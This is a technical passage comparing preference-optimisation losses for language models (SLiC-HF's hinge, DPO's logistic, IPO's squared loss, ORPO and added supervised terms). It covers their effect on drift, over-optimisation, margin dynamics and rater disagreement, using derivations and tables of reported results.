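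For the final 2022 models, Zhao and colleagues chose the KL regulariser, fixed the product of the learning rate and λ at 10⁻⁵, and tuned the learning rate for each task. The best learning rate was 10⁻⁵ on the CNN/DailyMail news summaries, so λ was 1, but it was 10⁻⁶ on the SAMSum dialogue summaries, so λ was 10. The regulariser's weight relative to the hinge therefore varied tenfold between tasks, which makes it hard to recommend a single value.

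The choice of fine-tuned checkpoint to start calibration from made a larger difference. Starting from the checkpoint with the best validation perplexity gave a gain of 4.93%, compared with 3.96% for the one with the best ROUGE. Most of the difference came from CNN/DailyMail. These runs combined cross-entropy with the expected-reward loss instead of the hinge, so the result may not carry over exactly. A possible reason is that cross-entropy conflicts less with the starting point when the model already fits unseen references as well as it can, but Zhao and colleagues did not test this.

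In SLiC-HF, the choice of target text had no consistent effect. The win rates below are against the human summaries, as judged by the ranking model:

| Model that ordered the pairs | Target: human references | Target: best-ranked samples |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking model | 86.21% | 85.51% |
| Reward model | 82.42% | 83.52% |

References did better in one row and best-ranked samples in the other. With about 6,000 validation posts, each win rate has a standard error of around half a point, so neither difference is convincing. Best-ranked samples improved supervised training, but they did not add to the improvement from the hinge loss, probably because the pairs already contained the same information. The practical benefit of using best-ranked samples is that SLiC-HF can run without human-written summaries. But the comparison has no run without the cross-entropy term, so it cannot show whether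 either target was needed.

Liu and colleagues did test its removal, in the rejection-sampling study. They varied the weight of the cross-entropy term with the raw hinge on pairs of SFT samples, with these win rates on Reddit summaries:

| Weight of cross-entropy | Proxy (ranking model) | Prompted judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.2% | 67.3% |
| 0.5 | 90.5% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 90.3% | 67.8% |
| 50 | 90.8% | 67.8% |
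| 500 | 90.1% | 67.4% |

They saw no strong gain from the cross-entropy term and dropped it, which also made the setup more like DPO's. All four runs with the term scored higher with the prompted judge than the run without it, but by half a point at most.

The flat results are odd. At a weight of 500, the gradient of the loss as written should come almost entirely from cross-entropy. In the same study, a model trained only with cross-entropy on the best-ranked samples scored 74.8% on the proxy and 53.8% with the prompted judge. A weight of 500 should have lowered the scores towards that level, or further if the targets were human references. The appendix does not explain why the scores stayed flat. The weights may not have worked as the formula suggests, in which case the table is only weak evidence that the term makes no difference.

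### What quality scores can reveal about drift

None of these ablations measured the KL divergence from the SFT model. They show that the summaries scored about as well with and without the cross-entropy term, which is useful to a developer who only wants good summaries. But models with similar scores can drift from the SFT model by very different amounts.

One reason is over-optimisation, in which quality rises and then falls as a model drifts. Two models on opposite sides of the peak can have the same score, so a regulariser could cut drift substantially without changing the score.

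The decoding method used in testing also affects whether drift is visible. Both SLiC papers mainly used beam search, which can return the same summary from two models even if one assigns it a thousand times the probability. The two models would then have identical ROUGE scores and win rates, but ordinary sampling would show that one had lost most of its variety.

In the study by Song and colleagues, the 1.4-billion-parameter model trained with the reverse-KL term drifted 40% less than the one trained with DPO alone. Its win rate, judged by GPT-4, was 46.4%, compared with 42.2% for DPO alone, with a standard deviation of about 2.5 points across three training runs. Nobody could have inferred such a large difference in drift from the win rates alone.

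Summary length provides some direct evidence about SLiC-HF. The human references averaged 27 words and supervised training on the best-ranked samples gave 28, but the SLiC-HF models wrote about 38 with either target. It is unknown whether a larger λ would have kept their summaries closer in length to the target texts, because Zhao and colleagues do not list λ among their hyperparameters. The version with the highest win rate wrote summaries 61% longer than the SFT model's, yet word overlap with the references (ROUGE-1) fell only from 35.1 to 34.5.

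A more direct test, which would take little compute, would be to sample a few thousand outputs from the final model and score them under both that model and the SFT model. The average difference in log-likelihood estimates the reverse KL. Doing the same with samples from the SFT model estimates the forward KL. Repeating both measurements on models trained with several values of λ, including zero, would show how much drift the cross-entropy term prevents.

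## Supervised terms on preferred outputs in other preference losses

The ablations of SLiC's cross-entropy term were inconclusive, perhaps partly because the hinge loss has zero gradient once the margin is met. The gradient of DPO's logistic loss shrinks but never reaches zero, so a term that keeps the preferred output's probability from falling matters more there. Several groups have added one, usually with the preferred output itself as the target text.

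### From RRHF to Llama 3.1

RRHF (Rank Responses to align Human Feedback), from 2023, is the method most similar to SLiC-HF. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* describes RRHF as ranking several responses with a reward model and applying a hinge loss to their log-likelihoods per token. The target margin is zero, so the hinge loss is zero once the likelihoods are in the right order. A cross-entropy term trains the model on the response with the highest reward.

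In 2024, CPO and ORPO combined the supervised term with logistic preference losses. Contrastive preference optimisation (CPO), developed for machine translation, is nearly SLiC-HF with a logistic function in place of the hinge. It uses raw likelihoods without a reference model and includes a supervised term on the preferred output. ORPO skips the separate SFT stage and makes cross-entropy the main loss, so its coefficient λ multiplies the preference term rather than the supervised one. The preference term compares the log-odds of the two outputs, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the geometric mean of an output's token probabilities.

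The same year, researchers added the term to DPO itself. Pang, Yuan and colleagues used a weight of 1 in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, where a model trains on its own correct and incorrect chains of reasoning. Nvidia searched weights from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³ for Nemotron-4 340B, and Meta used 0.2 for Llama 3.1. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025), which describes a model trained to grade other models' answers, reports trying 0.5 and 1 and choosing 1.

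### What a coefficient is worth

These numbers are hard to compare because the preference losses push with different weights. The hinge's push has a weight of 1, so λ in SLiC is the ratio of the supervised push to the preference push. DPO's push has a weight of βσ(−βρ), which starts at β/2. With β = 0.1 and λ = 1, the supervised push starts out 20 times as strong as DPO's.

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, object to the supervised term because its weight λ stays fixed while DPO's gradient weight shrinks as the log-ratio margin grows. At βρ = 3, DPO's gradient weight is about a tenth of its starting value. The supervised term therefore increasingly dominates, and they warn that the model may then overfit to the preferred outputs and move away from the reference model.

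They also mapped the combined loss for one prompt, with reference probabilities of 0.4 for the preferred output and 0.1 for the rejected one. At weights of 0.01 and 0.1, the map looked like DPO's, where driving the rejected output's probability to zero is enough to minimise the loss, whatever the preferred output's probability. A weight of 1 also favoured raising the preferred output's probability, and a weight of 10 pulled the model far from the reference.

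The objection depends on both losses being summed over tokens. Pang and colleagues average the supervised loss over tokens but leave DPO's log-ratios as sums. For a 200-token answer, averaging divides the supervised gradient by 200, so its starting ratio to the DPO gradient falls from 20 to 0.1. A supervised term with a weight of 1 can therefore be dominant or minor, depending on whether its loss is summed or averaged.

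### Why the term might prevent over-optimisation

In *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) give a theoretical reason for the supervised term. (This is not the Liu group from the rejection-sampling study.) They trace over-optimisation to outputs that the comparisons barely cover, where a reward model can fit the data and still be badly wrong.

Their example has three outputs, a, b and c, with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, and the only comparison prefers a to b. DPO's loss reaches its minimum when b's probability is zero, however much probability a has. Probabilities of 0.5, 0 and 0.5 therefore give the same loss as 1, 0 and 0. But the first set has an expected reward of 0.5, below the reference model's 0.675. Adding −log P(a) to the loss leaves 1, 0 and 0 as the only minimum.

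To handle the general case, Liu and colleagues look for the policy that does best against a hostile reward model:

max over π, min over r of { η · E[r(x, y) − r(x, y_b) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)] + L(r) }

The policy π generates y, and a fixed baseline distribution supplies y_b. L(r) is the average logistic loss of the reward model r on the comparisons, and η is a weight, not a learning rate. The adversary chooses a reward model that gives the policy a low reward relative to the baseline, but L(r) penalizes reward models that contradict the comparisons. In the example, the adversary can lower the reward of c without increasing L(r), so a policy that generates c scores badly. The formula subtracts the baseline's reward because comparisons only provide information about differences in reward.

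Nobody could easily train a language model on this directly. Three steps turn it into an ordinary loss:

1. Swap the order, so that the adversary chooses r first and the policy responds.
2. Insert π_r, the policy's best response to r, which is the known optimum of the KL-regularised objective. Its value is β log Z, which leaves η · E[β log Z − r(x, y_b)] + L(r) for the adversary to minimise.
3. Write r in terms of π_r, as in the derivation of DPO. The β log Z terms cancel, and L(r) becomes DPO's loss.

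Apart from a constant, the result is

L_DPO + ηβ · E[−log π(y_b|x)]

This is DPO plus cross-entropy on the baseline outputs, with λ = ηβ. Liu and colleagues therefore call the supervised loss an implicit adversarial regulariser.

The swap in the first step requires a compact set of reward functions and an objective that behaves like a convex function of r. Linear reward models with bounded coefficients qualify, but the functions that a neural network of fixed size can represent generally don't form a convex set. The KL term makes the policy's best response unique, so the swapped problem gives the same policy as the original.

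### The guarantee and the experiments

The theorem compares the trained policy with any target policy that the data cover well enough, as measured by a coefficient C. For a given reward model, take the ratio of its average error on the target policy's outputs, relative to the baseline's, to its root-mean-square error on the comparison data. C is the largest such ratio over all reward models considered. If C is small, a reward model that is accurate on the data can't be far wrong about the target policy. The data need not cover bad outputs, but they have to cover the baseline, so the preferred outputs are a natural choice of baseline.

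Suppose there are N comparisons, all rewards lie between 0 and R, and β = 1/√N. With high probability, the target policy's expected reward then exceeds the trained policy's by at most

[√6 · (1 + e^R)² · (C² + 1) · ι + 4 · KL(target ‖ reference)] / (4√N)

where ι is at least 1 and grows slowly with the complexity of the reward models. Four times as many comparisons roughly halve the limit. The theorem also sets η in proportion to 1/√N, so the weight λ = ηβ shrinks roughly as 1/N.

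The theorem's limit on the gap depends heavily on R. With 60,000 comparisons, C and ι set to 1, and the KL term ignored, the limit is a useful 0.07 at R = 1, where raters prefer the best output to the worst 73% of the time. At R = 5, where they prefer it 99% of the time, the limit is about 112, but the gap can never exceed 5, so the theorem is of little use for clear-cut preferences at realistic data sizes.

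Liu and colleagues tested the loss on two models with about 7 billion parameters, using the preferred outputs as the baseline:

| Measure | Mistral: DPO | Mistral: DPO with term | Gemma: DPO | Gemma: DPO with term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head-to-head win rate (GPT-4 as judge) | 44.0% | 56.0% | 46.0% | 54.0% |
| MT-Bench score (1 to 10) | 7.28 | 7.38 | 7.69 | 7.92 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled win rate | 21.2% | 23.3% | 15.4% | 15.5% |

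Every result is better with the supervised term, but most of the differences are small. The two head-to-head comparisons used 150 prompts each, which gives a standard error of about 4 points, so neither is decisive. A separate run averaged the supervised loss over tokens and gave it a weight of 0.2. Accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems rose from 45.3% to 49.9%, while the main coding score stayed at 54.2%.

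The clearest effect was that the preferred outputs kept a notably higher log-probability than under DPO alone. This fits the theory, but it would also happen if the supervised term only raised the likelihood of its targets, so it doesn't test the adversarial explanation in particular.

The size of the effect is also puzzling. Liu and colleagues set η to 0.005. Since λ = ηβ, the supervised push should start at 1% of DPO's, and a push that weak could hardly have had a visible effect. Perhaps their code used 0.005 directly as λ.

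### Does the theorem cover SLiC?

None of the three steps needs the logistic function. The swap needs a convex preference loss, which the hinge is, and the other two steps need the KL term. With a hinge in place of the logistic loss, the same derivation gives

max(0, 1 − βρ) − ηβ · log P(y_b)

This is the relative hinge plus a supervised term, which most papers that test "SLiC" in its relative form leave out.

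SLiC-HF as published has no reference model, but it fits the formula if the reference distribution gives every output the same probability. The log-ratio margin ρ then equals m, and setting β = 1/δ and η = λ gives SLiC-HF's loss, up to a constant factor. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) suggest interpreting SimPO with the same uniform reference distribution in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*.

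SLiC-HF solves a problem of this kind, but its KL term measures the distance from random strings of tokens, not from the SFT model, so it only rewards variety. That leaves only the comparisons and the cross-entropy term to keep the model writing sensible text.

The guarantee does not carry over, even to the relative hinge. Its proof relies on the logistic loss in two places:

- With enough data, the true reward has to fit the comparisons at least as well as any other. If the true difference in reward is 0.5, raters prefer the better output 62% of the time, and the logistic loss is lowest at exactly 0.5. The hinge is lowest at a difference of 1, so it prefers a wrong reward.
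- A good fit has to imply accurate reward differences. The logistic function always has some slope, so a wrong difference shows up in the loss. On a consistently labelled pair, the hinge gives differences of 2 and 10 the same loss of zero.

The sample-rank version of SLiC-HF also has a coverage problem, because its pairs contain only samples from the SFT model. These pairs always include the best-ranked samples but may not cover human-written references. The theory therefore implies that best-ranked samples are better targets, although Zhao and colleagues found no consistent difference between the two kinds of target.

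### Varying or removing the term

*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a sweep of five weights for the supervised term, from 0.01 to 0.5, using DPO on Llama 3 8B. The best weight, 0.03, raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 24.3% to 26.1%, but the raw win rate stayed at 21.9%. The share of held-out pairs in which the preferred output was more likely than the rejected one rose only from 55.9% to 56.3%. Because the weight was selected on AlpacaEval 2 itself, the gain in length-controlled win rate is probably somewhat inflated.

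The sweep stopped at 0.5 because the weighted supervised loss was then about as large as DPO's loss at the start of training. DPO's loss starts at log 2, or 0.69, so the unweighted supervised loss must have been about 1.4 nats, which only makes sense as an average per token. For a 200-token answer and β = 0.01, the supervised gradient is half as large as DPO's at a weight of 0.5 and 3% as large at 0.03. Since equal losses can have different gradients, the sweep may never have reached a weight at which the supervised term dominates early training.

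Gorbatovski and colleagues tested the other extreme by removing the supervised term from ORPO, where it has full weight. Starting from an SFT version of Llama 3.1 8B, they measured these length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Training from the SFT model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| ORPO with its supervised term | 13.4% |
| ORPO without it | 24.1% |
| DPO | 23.4% |

Adding the supervised term nearly halved the win rate. The SFT stage had already trained on the same dataset, so the term largely repeated that training. Without its supervised term, ORPO still favours raising the likelihood of the preferred output, which the hinge alone does not. Its log-odds loss pushes log p up for the preferred output and down for the rejected one, with a strength proportional to 1/(1 − p). If the preferred output has p = 0.5 and the rejected one has p = 0.3, the upward push is 1.4 times the downward one.

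### Stable preferred outputs, lost abilities

A November 2026 study shows that a stable likelihood for preferred outputs can guarantee little. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026, not the Yuan of the gradient-entanglement analysis) trained Qwen3.5-4B on tasks about company filings. The SFT stage used 862 examples, including prose answers, tool calls and short labels for routing a query to the right system.

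Yuan then trained the model on 549 preference pairs. In 378, the preferred output was a detailed prose answer and the rejected one was a shortened copy without its numbers and dates. In the other 171, the preferred output was a tool call and the rejected one named the wrong tool. The loss was DPO with per-token averages and β = 0.5, plus a supervised term of weight 0.5. At the start of training, the supervised term raises the likelihood of the preferred output twice as strongly as the DPO term does. Yuan repeated the training with eight random seeds, updating only 0.034% of the parameters.

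The scaled margin βρ grew to about 7, or 14 nats per token. The preferred outputs contributed between −0.07 and +0.05 to it at the checkpoints, so at least 96% of the margin came from lowering the probability of the rejected outputs, whose tokens became roughly a million times less likely on average. These figures come from the compressed 4-bit model that Yuan trained. With the same updates on the uncompressed model, the margin was only about 3, but the probability of the preferred outputs again ended close to its starting value.

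Yuan tested three abilities before and after preference training:

| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in log-probability of the correct answer, per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract three fields from a filing | 97.5% | 97.0% | −0.15 nats |
| Write a tool call | 98.8% | 95.2% | −1.04 nats |
| Choose one of five routing labels | 93.8% | 63.6% | −1.47 nats |

Routing accuracy fell for every seed, to between 49% and 77%. Some errors were invented labels, such as one built from the words of the query, and the rest were valid labels in the wrong place.

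The preference pairs contained no routing labels, so the supervised term didn't directly protect them. The pairs also contained no extraction answers, yet the model retained its extraction ability, perhaps because those answers share company names and section titles with the training pairs. This is only a guess, since the study covered just three tasks. Yuan also didn't run a version without the supervised term, so we can't tell from the study whether the term reduced the damage, had no effect or added to it.

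The SFT data did contain routing labels. A cross-entropy term on that data, like the one Jiang and colleagues used to preserve mathematical ability, would have trained the model on them directly. The choice of target text may matter more than the coefficient for limiting drift.

Stopping earlier might also have helped. Routing accuracy had fallen by 12 points when the margin was about 2 nats per token, and by 35 points when it was about 6. A relative hinge with a target of 1 nat per token would have had zero gradient on most pairs before the larger drop, though Yuan did not test one.

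### The cost of imitating preferred outputs

A preferred output is only the better of two, and both may be poor. A supervised term still trains the model to write it, whereas a preference loss only trains the model to favour it over something worse. ORPO's low score with the term is consistent with this problem. To reduce the risk for Nemotron-4, Nvidia's team used a reward model to select pairs with high-quality preferred outputs.

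The term could also reduce diversity, since having a single target per prompt rewards the model for writing only that target. A large and varied set of targets should have the opposite effect, so the risk is greatest when training repeatedly on a few similar texts. The experiments above measured win rates, accuracy and likelihood but not variety, so there is little evidence on this point.

A small weight on the supervised term limits both drawbacks, and an adaptive weight can shrink when the term is no longer needed. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) weights the DPO loss by α and the supervised loss by 1 − α, where α is the geometric mean of the preferred output's token probabilities. The supervised loss has four times DPO's weight at α = 0.2 and one ninth of it at α = 0.9. If the preferred output's probability falls, the supervised weight rises again.

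*Reg-DPO* (2025), on video generation, ties the supervised weight to the current strength of DPO's gradient. At the default setting, the push on the preferred output is always twice the push on the rejected one, so neither loss dominates as training proceeds. In tests of five fixed weights, results improved steadily as the weight rose, and the term smoothed out sudden jumps in the loss. ORPO showed the reverse pattern, so the best weight depends on the task and the data.

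DPO-Positive adds a penalty only when the preferred output becomes less likely than it was under the reference model, so the penalty does not reward imitation beyond that point. Cho and colleagues argue that this penalty is too weak, because the loss can still reach its minimum just by driving the rejected output's probability to zero.

Bounded-DPO replaces P(y−) in DPO's loss with a mixture, λP(y−) + (1 − λ)π_ref(y−), where λ is between 0 and 1. The mixture can't fall below (1 − λ)π_ref(y−), so pushing the rejected output's probability towards zero reduces the loss by only a limited amount. For a single pair, if training never raises the loss, the preferred output keeps at least 1 − λ of its original probability, a guarantee that SLiC's hinge doesn't give. At λ = 0.5, the preferred output can lose at most half its probability, which is a drop of 0.69 nats in log-probability.

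## How the margin moves under hinge, logistic and squared losses

A supervised term affects which outputs gain probability. The final gap between a pair's two outputs depends mainly on the shape of the preference loss, especially its slope once the pair has reached its target.

### Slopes on a common scale

Tang and colleagues write all three losses as functions of z = βρ, the log-ratio margin multiplied by β. The relative hinge is max(0, 1 − z), DPO's logistic loss is log(1 + e^−z), and IPO's squared loss is (z − 1)². Training from the reference model starts at z = 0. The slopes with respect to z are:

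| Loss | z = 0 | z = 1 | z = 2 | z = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | −0.5 | −0.27 | −0.12 | −0.007 |
| Squared (IPO) | −2 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Hinge | −1 | kink: −1 below, 0 above | 0 | 0 |

A negative slope in the loss widens the margin and a positive slope narrows it. At β = 0.1, z = 5 means a log-ratio margin of 50 nats. There the hinge loss has no effect, DPO's logistic loss still widens the margin with about 1.3% of its initial strength, and IPO's squared loss narrows the margin four times as strongly as it first widened it.

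IPO papers usually write the loss as (ρ − 1/(2τ))², which has its minimum at ρ = 1/(2τ). Setting this equal to the target of 1/β gives β = 2τ, so a run with τ = 0.1 has a target of 5 nats, not 10. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) calls this parameter β instead of τ, so an IPO run "at β = 0.1" can have a target of 5 or 10 nats depending on the paper. The usual form also equals (z − 1)² divided by 4τ², so its gradient is 25 times as large at τ = 0.1, which matters for plain gradient descent but much less for Adam.

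### The motion of a single pair

Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Under gradient flow, a pair's margin moves at a speed equal to minus the slope of its loss with respect to ρ, times ‖∇ρ‖², the squared length of the margin's gradient. If ‖∇ρ‖² stays constant, choosing a suitable unit of time removes it from the equation:

dρ/dt = −β f′(βρ)

Here f is the loss as a function of z. Starting from ρ = 0, the solutions are:

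- **Hinge:** ρ = βt until t = 1/β², then ρ = 1/β.
- **Squared:** ρ = (1/β)(1 − e^(−2β²t)).
- **Logistic:** z + e^z = 1 + β²t, so ρ ≈ (1/β) log(β²t) when t is large.

*Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane, 2026) derives the squared and logistic solutions, and the hinge solution follows in the same way. The paper's squared solution converges four times more slowly because the paper uses the loss (τρ − ½)², which is a quarter of (z − 1)².

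At β = 0.1, the margins in nats are:

| Time t | Hinge | Squared | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 10 | 8.6 | 4.4 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 21.8 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 10 | 45.7 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 10 | 69.0 |

Under the logistic loss, the margin grows slowest at first and reaches 10 nats only at t = 272. It then keeps growing, by about 23 nats (10 × log 10) for each tenfold increase in training time. DPO's final margin therefore depends on when training ends. Under the other two losses, the margin hardly changes once t is well past 1/β².

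The raw hinge moves the log-likelihood margin m in the same way, but with SLiC's cross-entropy term added, the margin can keep changing after the hinge stops moving it. If a prompt had only two possible outputs, the cross-entropy term −log P(y+) would equal log(1 + e^−m), a logistic loss on the raw margin with β = 1. It would keep widening the margin logarithmically after the hinge had stopped. In a real model with many possible outputs, the term can also narrow the margin, as in the earlier gradient example.

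Xu and colleagues use the two-output model to compare supervised training with DPO. Supervised training on the preferred output lowers the rejected output's probability p at a rate proportional to p², so the decline slows quickly as p gets small. Xu and colleagues show that DPO's rate stays roughly proportional to p while p is above some fixed level. But for very small p, DPO's rate in this model is proportional to p^(1+β), which is very different from p² at β = 0.1 and the same at β = 1.

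### What the equations leave out

In the model that Xu and colleagues analyse, each of the two outputs has its own parameter, so ‖∇ρ‖² is exactly 2. A language model uses the same parameters for every pair and is trained in finite steps, usually with Adam.

With finite steps on an isolated pair, the hinge loss moves the margin past its target by at most one step, and the margin then stays there. The squared loss can move the margin back and forth across its target, and the margin diverges if the learning rate times ‖∇ρ‖² exceeds 1/β².

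Xu and colleagues model Adam as a rescaling of time. For a single pair, this changes how fast the margin grows, but it doesn't move the resting points or make an unbounded margin bounded. Adam divides each update by the recent size of the gradient, so DPO's steps need not shrink as its gradient does. The figure of 23 nats per tenfold increase therefore applies to gradient flow, and a run with Adam could behave quite differently.

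Updates on other pairs can also move the resting points. To allow for this, Xu and colleagues replace β with an "effective" value, which they fit once for each dataset size and can't yet predict. This approximation has limits. One of their DPO runs at β = 0.1 reached a margin of 1,540 nats after 2,000 steps. At that margin, z is 154 and a pair's own logistic weight is about 10⁻⁶⁷, so the late growth must have come mostly from something the one-pair equation leaves out, such as updates on other pairs.

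### Where training effectively stops

Real training ends long before a logistic margin becomes infinite. Kruzhilov models this with a tolerance, written κ here, and assumes that a pair stops moving once the slope of its loss with respect to ρ is smaller than κ. The tolerance stands for gradient noise, learning-rate decay and the limited length of the run, all at a fixed peak learning rate. DPO's slope has size βσ(−βρ), and setting this equal to κ gives the stopping margin

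ρ* = (1/β) log(β/κ − 1), for β > 2κ

DPO's slope is β/2 at the start. If β is 2κ or less, the slope is already within the tolerance κ and the pair never moves. As β rises above 2κ, ρ* increases until β is about 4.6κ and then falls. Lowering β can therefore reduce drift, even though β is usually viewed as the strength of a KL penalty.

Under the same rule, the margin stops at 1/β for the hinge loss when β > κ, and at (1/β)(1 − κ/(2β)) for the squared loss when β > κ/2. The table uses κ = 0.001. Kruzhilov estimated κ at about 0.0006 from DPO runs with stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

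| β | Logistic | Squared | Hinge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0 nats | 375 nats | 500 nats |
| 0.0046 | 278 nats | 194 nats | 217 nats |
| 0.01 | 220 nats | 95 nats | 100 nats |
| 0.1 | 46 nats | 10 nats | 10 nats |
| 0.5 | 12 nats | 2 nats | 2 nats |

At β = 0.1, DPO moves the margin more than four times as far as the other two losses. It would need a β of about 0.65 to stop near 10 nats. Using the same β for all three losses therefore does not compare them at the same amount of drift.

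The top row is unrealistic because a single tolerance only roughly represents the length of a run. At β = 0.002, the hinge takes 250,000 time units to reach its target. If training ends at time T, the hinge's margin is the smaller of βT and 1/β, which is largest at β = 1/√T. So with a fixed training budget, the hinge also drifts less when β is very small.

Adam largely removes this effect by cancelling the factor of β in the gradient. The cancellation fails only when the gradient is so small that the stabilising constant in Adam's denominator dominates it. Kruzhilov estimates that, at the start of two AdamW runs, half of the update was lost at β ≈ 10⁻⁵ in one and β ≈ 7 × 10⁻⁷ in the other. Both thresholds fell later in training. Typical values of β, from 0.01 to 0.2, are far above these thresholds.

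Kruzhilov also warns against using DPO's loss to compare runs with different values of β, because the loss depends on β and ρ only through z. Some of Kruzhilov's DPO runs had nearly identical loss curves but KL divergences that differed several-fold. The warning applies equally to the relative hinge, where a loss of zero means a margin of at least 10 nats at β = 0.1 but at least 100 nats at β = 0.01.

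The proposed remedy is to divide DPO's loss by β, which makes its initial slope −½ for every β. The stopping margin becomes (1/β) log((1 − κ)/κ), or 6.9/β at κ = 0.001. This margin scales as 1/β, like the hinge's, but is nearly seven times as large. As β goes to infinity, the rescaled loss approaches max(0, −ρ), a hinge with a target of zero.

Changing the margin inside the loss also changes when a pair saturates. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) multiplies the rejected output's log-ratio by a gate g between 0 and 1, which shrinks as the rejected output becomes less probable. Suppose the preferred output has lost 2 nats relative to the reference model and the rejected one has lost 12. At β = 0.1, DPO's margin of 10 nats gives both outputs a weight of 0.27. With g = 0.5, the margin inside the loss is 4 nats, so the preferred output's weight rises to 0.40 and the rejected output's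 falls to 0.20. The gate weakens the downward push on the rejected output but keeps the pair active for longer. In a relative hinge, it would also delay the point at which the pair stops contributing to the gradient.

### When raters disagree

So far, every label has pointed the same way. Now suppose that a fraction η of raters prefers y+ (η is not a learning rate here). The expected loss on the pair is

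η f(z) + (1 − η) f(−z)

The z that minimizes the expected loss is log(η/(1 − η)) for the logistic loss and 2η − 1 for the squared loss, as Agarwal and colleagues note. For the hinge loss it is 1 whenever η is between one half and one, because raising z above 1 no longer reduces the loss on the majority label but still increases it on the minority label.

| Share preferring y+ | Logistic | Squared | Hinge |
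|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | anywhere from −1 to 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 1 | no limit | 1 | 1 or more |

All three losses put the outputs in the order that most raters prefer, but they move the margin by different amounts. The hinge eventually causes the most drift on contested pairs, where the evidence for any change is weakest. At β = 0.1, a 55% majority has a resting point of 10 nats under the hinge, 2 under the logistic loss and 1 under the squared loss. The logistic loss moves the margin further than the hinge once η exceeds 0.73, where the log-odds equal 1.

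The hinge loss reaches its target slowly, though, because opposing labels partly cancel, which multiplies its speed by 2η − 1. At η = 0.6, it takes five times as long as on a unanimous pair, so a short run may stop well before z = 1.

Disagreement among labels changes the logistic loss more fundamentally than the squared loss. Xu and colleagues average the push over many labels and show that any fixed rate of contradictory labels gives DPO a finite resting margin. Under the squared loss, disagreement moves the target but doesn't change the speed of convergence. DPO can still take a very long time to reach its resting margin. Near that margin, the logistic gap closes at a rate of β²η(1 − η), compared with 2β² for the squared loss, so at η = 0.99 the logistic loss is about 200 times slower.

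These results assume that the contradictory labels act on the same margin. Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, and a sufficiently flexible model could fit each label separately. Disagreement then affects the margins only through parameters that similar pairs share. The assumption is probably a reasonable approximation for a single pass over the data, but repeated passes let the model memorise individual labels.

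Whether the size of a majority should matter depends on what the labels mean. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the logistic loss recovers the true difference in reward. Tang and colleagues explain that the squared loss instead leads to a reward based on how often an output beats others in the data.

Developers can also add disagreement on purpose through label smoothing, which treats each label as if it had a small probability ε of being wrong. The logistic loss then has its minimum at a finite margin, even on unanimous pairs. At β = 0.1, that margin is about 29 nats for ε = 0.05 and 46 nats for ε = 0.01. Xu and colleagues point out that adding a target margin inside the logistic function, as SimPO does, doesn't create such a minimum. It shifts the loss curve, but the gradient still never reaches zero.

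### Losses that stop and losses that don't

Tang and colleagues extend the comparison to other classification losses, requiring only that the slope at z = 0 is negative. They argue that a loss's slope at large z largely determines how strongly it restrains the model. The last column of the table comes from their approximation near z = 0, explained below.

| Loss | Formula | Effect at large z | Equivalent β in IPO near z = 0 |
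|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | log(1 + e^−z) | pushes apart, ever more weakly | β/2 |
| Exponential | e^−z | pushes apart, ever more weakly | β |
| Savage | 1/(1 + e^z)² | pushes apart, ever more weakly | β/2 |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − z) | none | 0 |
| Truncated quadratic | max(0, 1 − z)² | none | β |
| Squared | (z − 1)² | pulls back | β |

They illustrate this with an example from the original IPO paper. There are three possible outputs, and in the data y₁ is always preferred to y₂ and y₃, and y₂ to y₃. The reference model gives each output a probability of one third, and β is 1. β is supposed to stop the model from moving too far from the reference model, but the logistic, exponential and Savage losses still drive the probability of y₁ towards 1. The other three losses keep the model closer to the reference model.

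Solving the example exactly for the three main losses gives these probabilities:

| Loss | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | Reverse KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.13 nats |
| Hinge | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.27 nats |
| Logistic, after unlimited training | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.10 nats |

Under the hinge loss, the margin between y₁ and y₃ reaches its target of 1 nat first, and that pair stops contributing to the gradient. The margins between neighbours are then only halfway to their targets. As they continue to grow, they widen the margin between y₁ and y₃ to 2 nats. The squared loss can't meet all three targets exactly, because the margins between neighbours add up to the margin between y₁ and y₃. Its minimum is at 0.67 nats between neighbours and 1.33 nats between y₁ and y₃.

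Using β = 1 makes the contrast look larger than it would at common values of β. At β = 0.1, the hinge loss would give y₁ a probability of 0.99995 and the squared loss would give it 0.9987. Both losses still stop widening the margin, but by then the model is nearly deterministic. Tang and colleagues also expect the losses that never stop to behave reasonably well on real data, where preferences are rarely unanimous.

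Updates on other pairs can carry a margin past its target, and then it matters whether the loss merely stops pushing or pulls the margin back. Xu and colleagues want a loss with a single stable resting margin and a push that is bounded but stays strong far from the target. The hinge meets these conditions below its target but does not move larger margins. The squared loss pulls larger margins back, but its force grows without limit as the margin moves away from the target.

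Their compromise is a Huber loss, which is squared near the target and linear further away. They call its limit, as the squared region shrinks to zero, a hinge-style loss. That limit is actually the absolute distance from the target, which penalizes margins above the target as strongly as those below, while a hinge loss penalizes only those below.

### Why the Taylor expansion fails for the hinge

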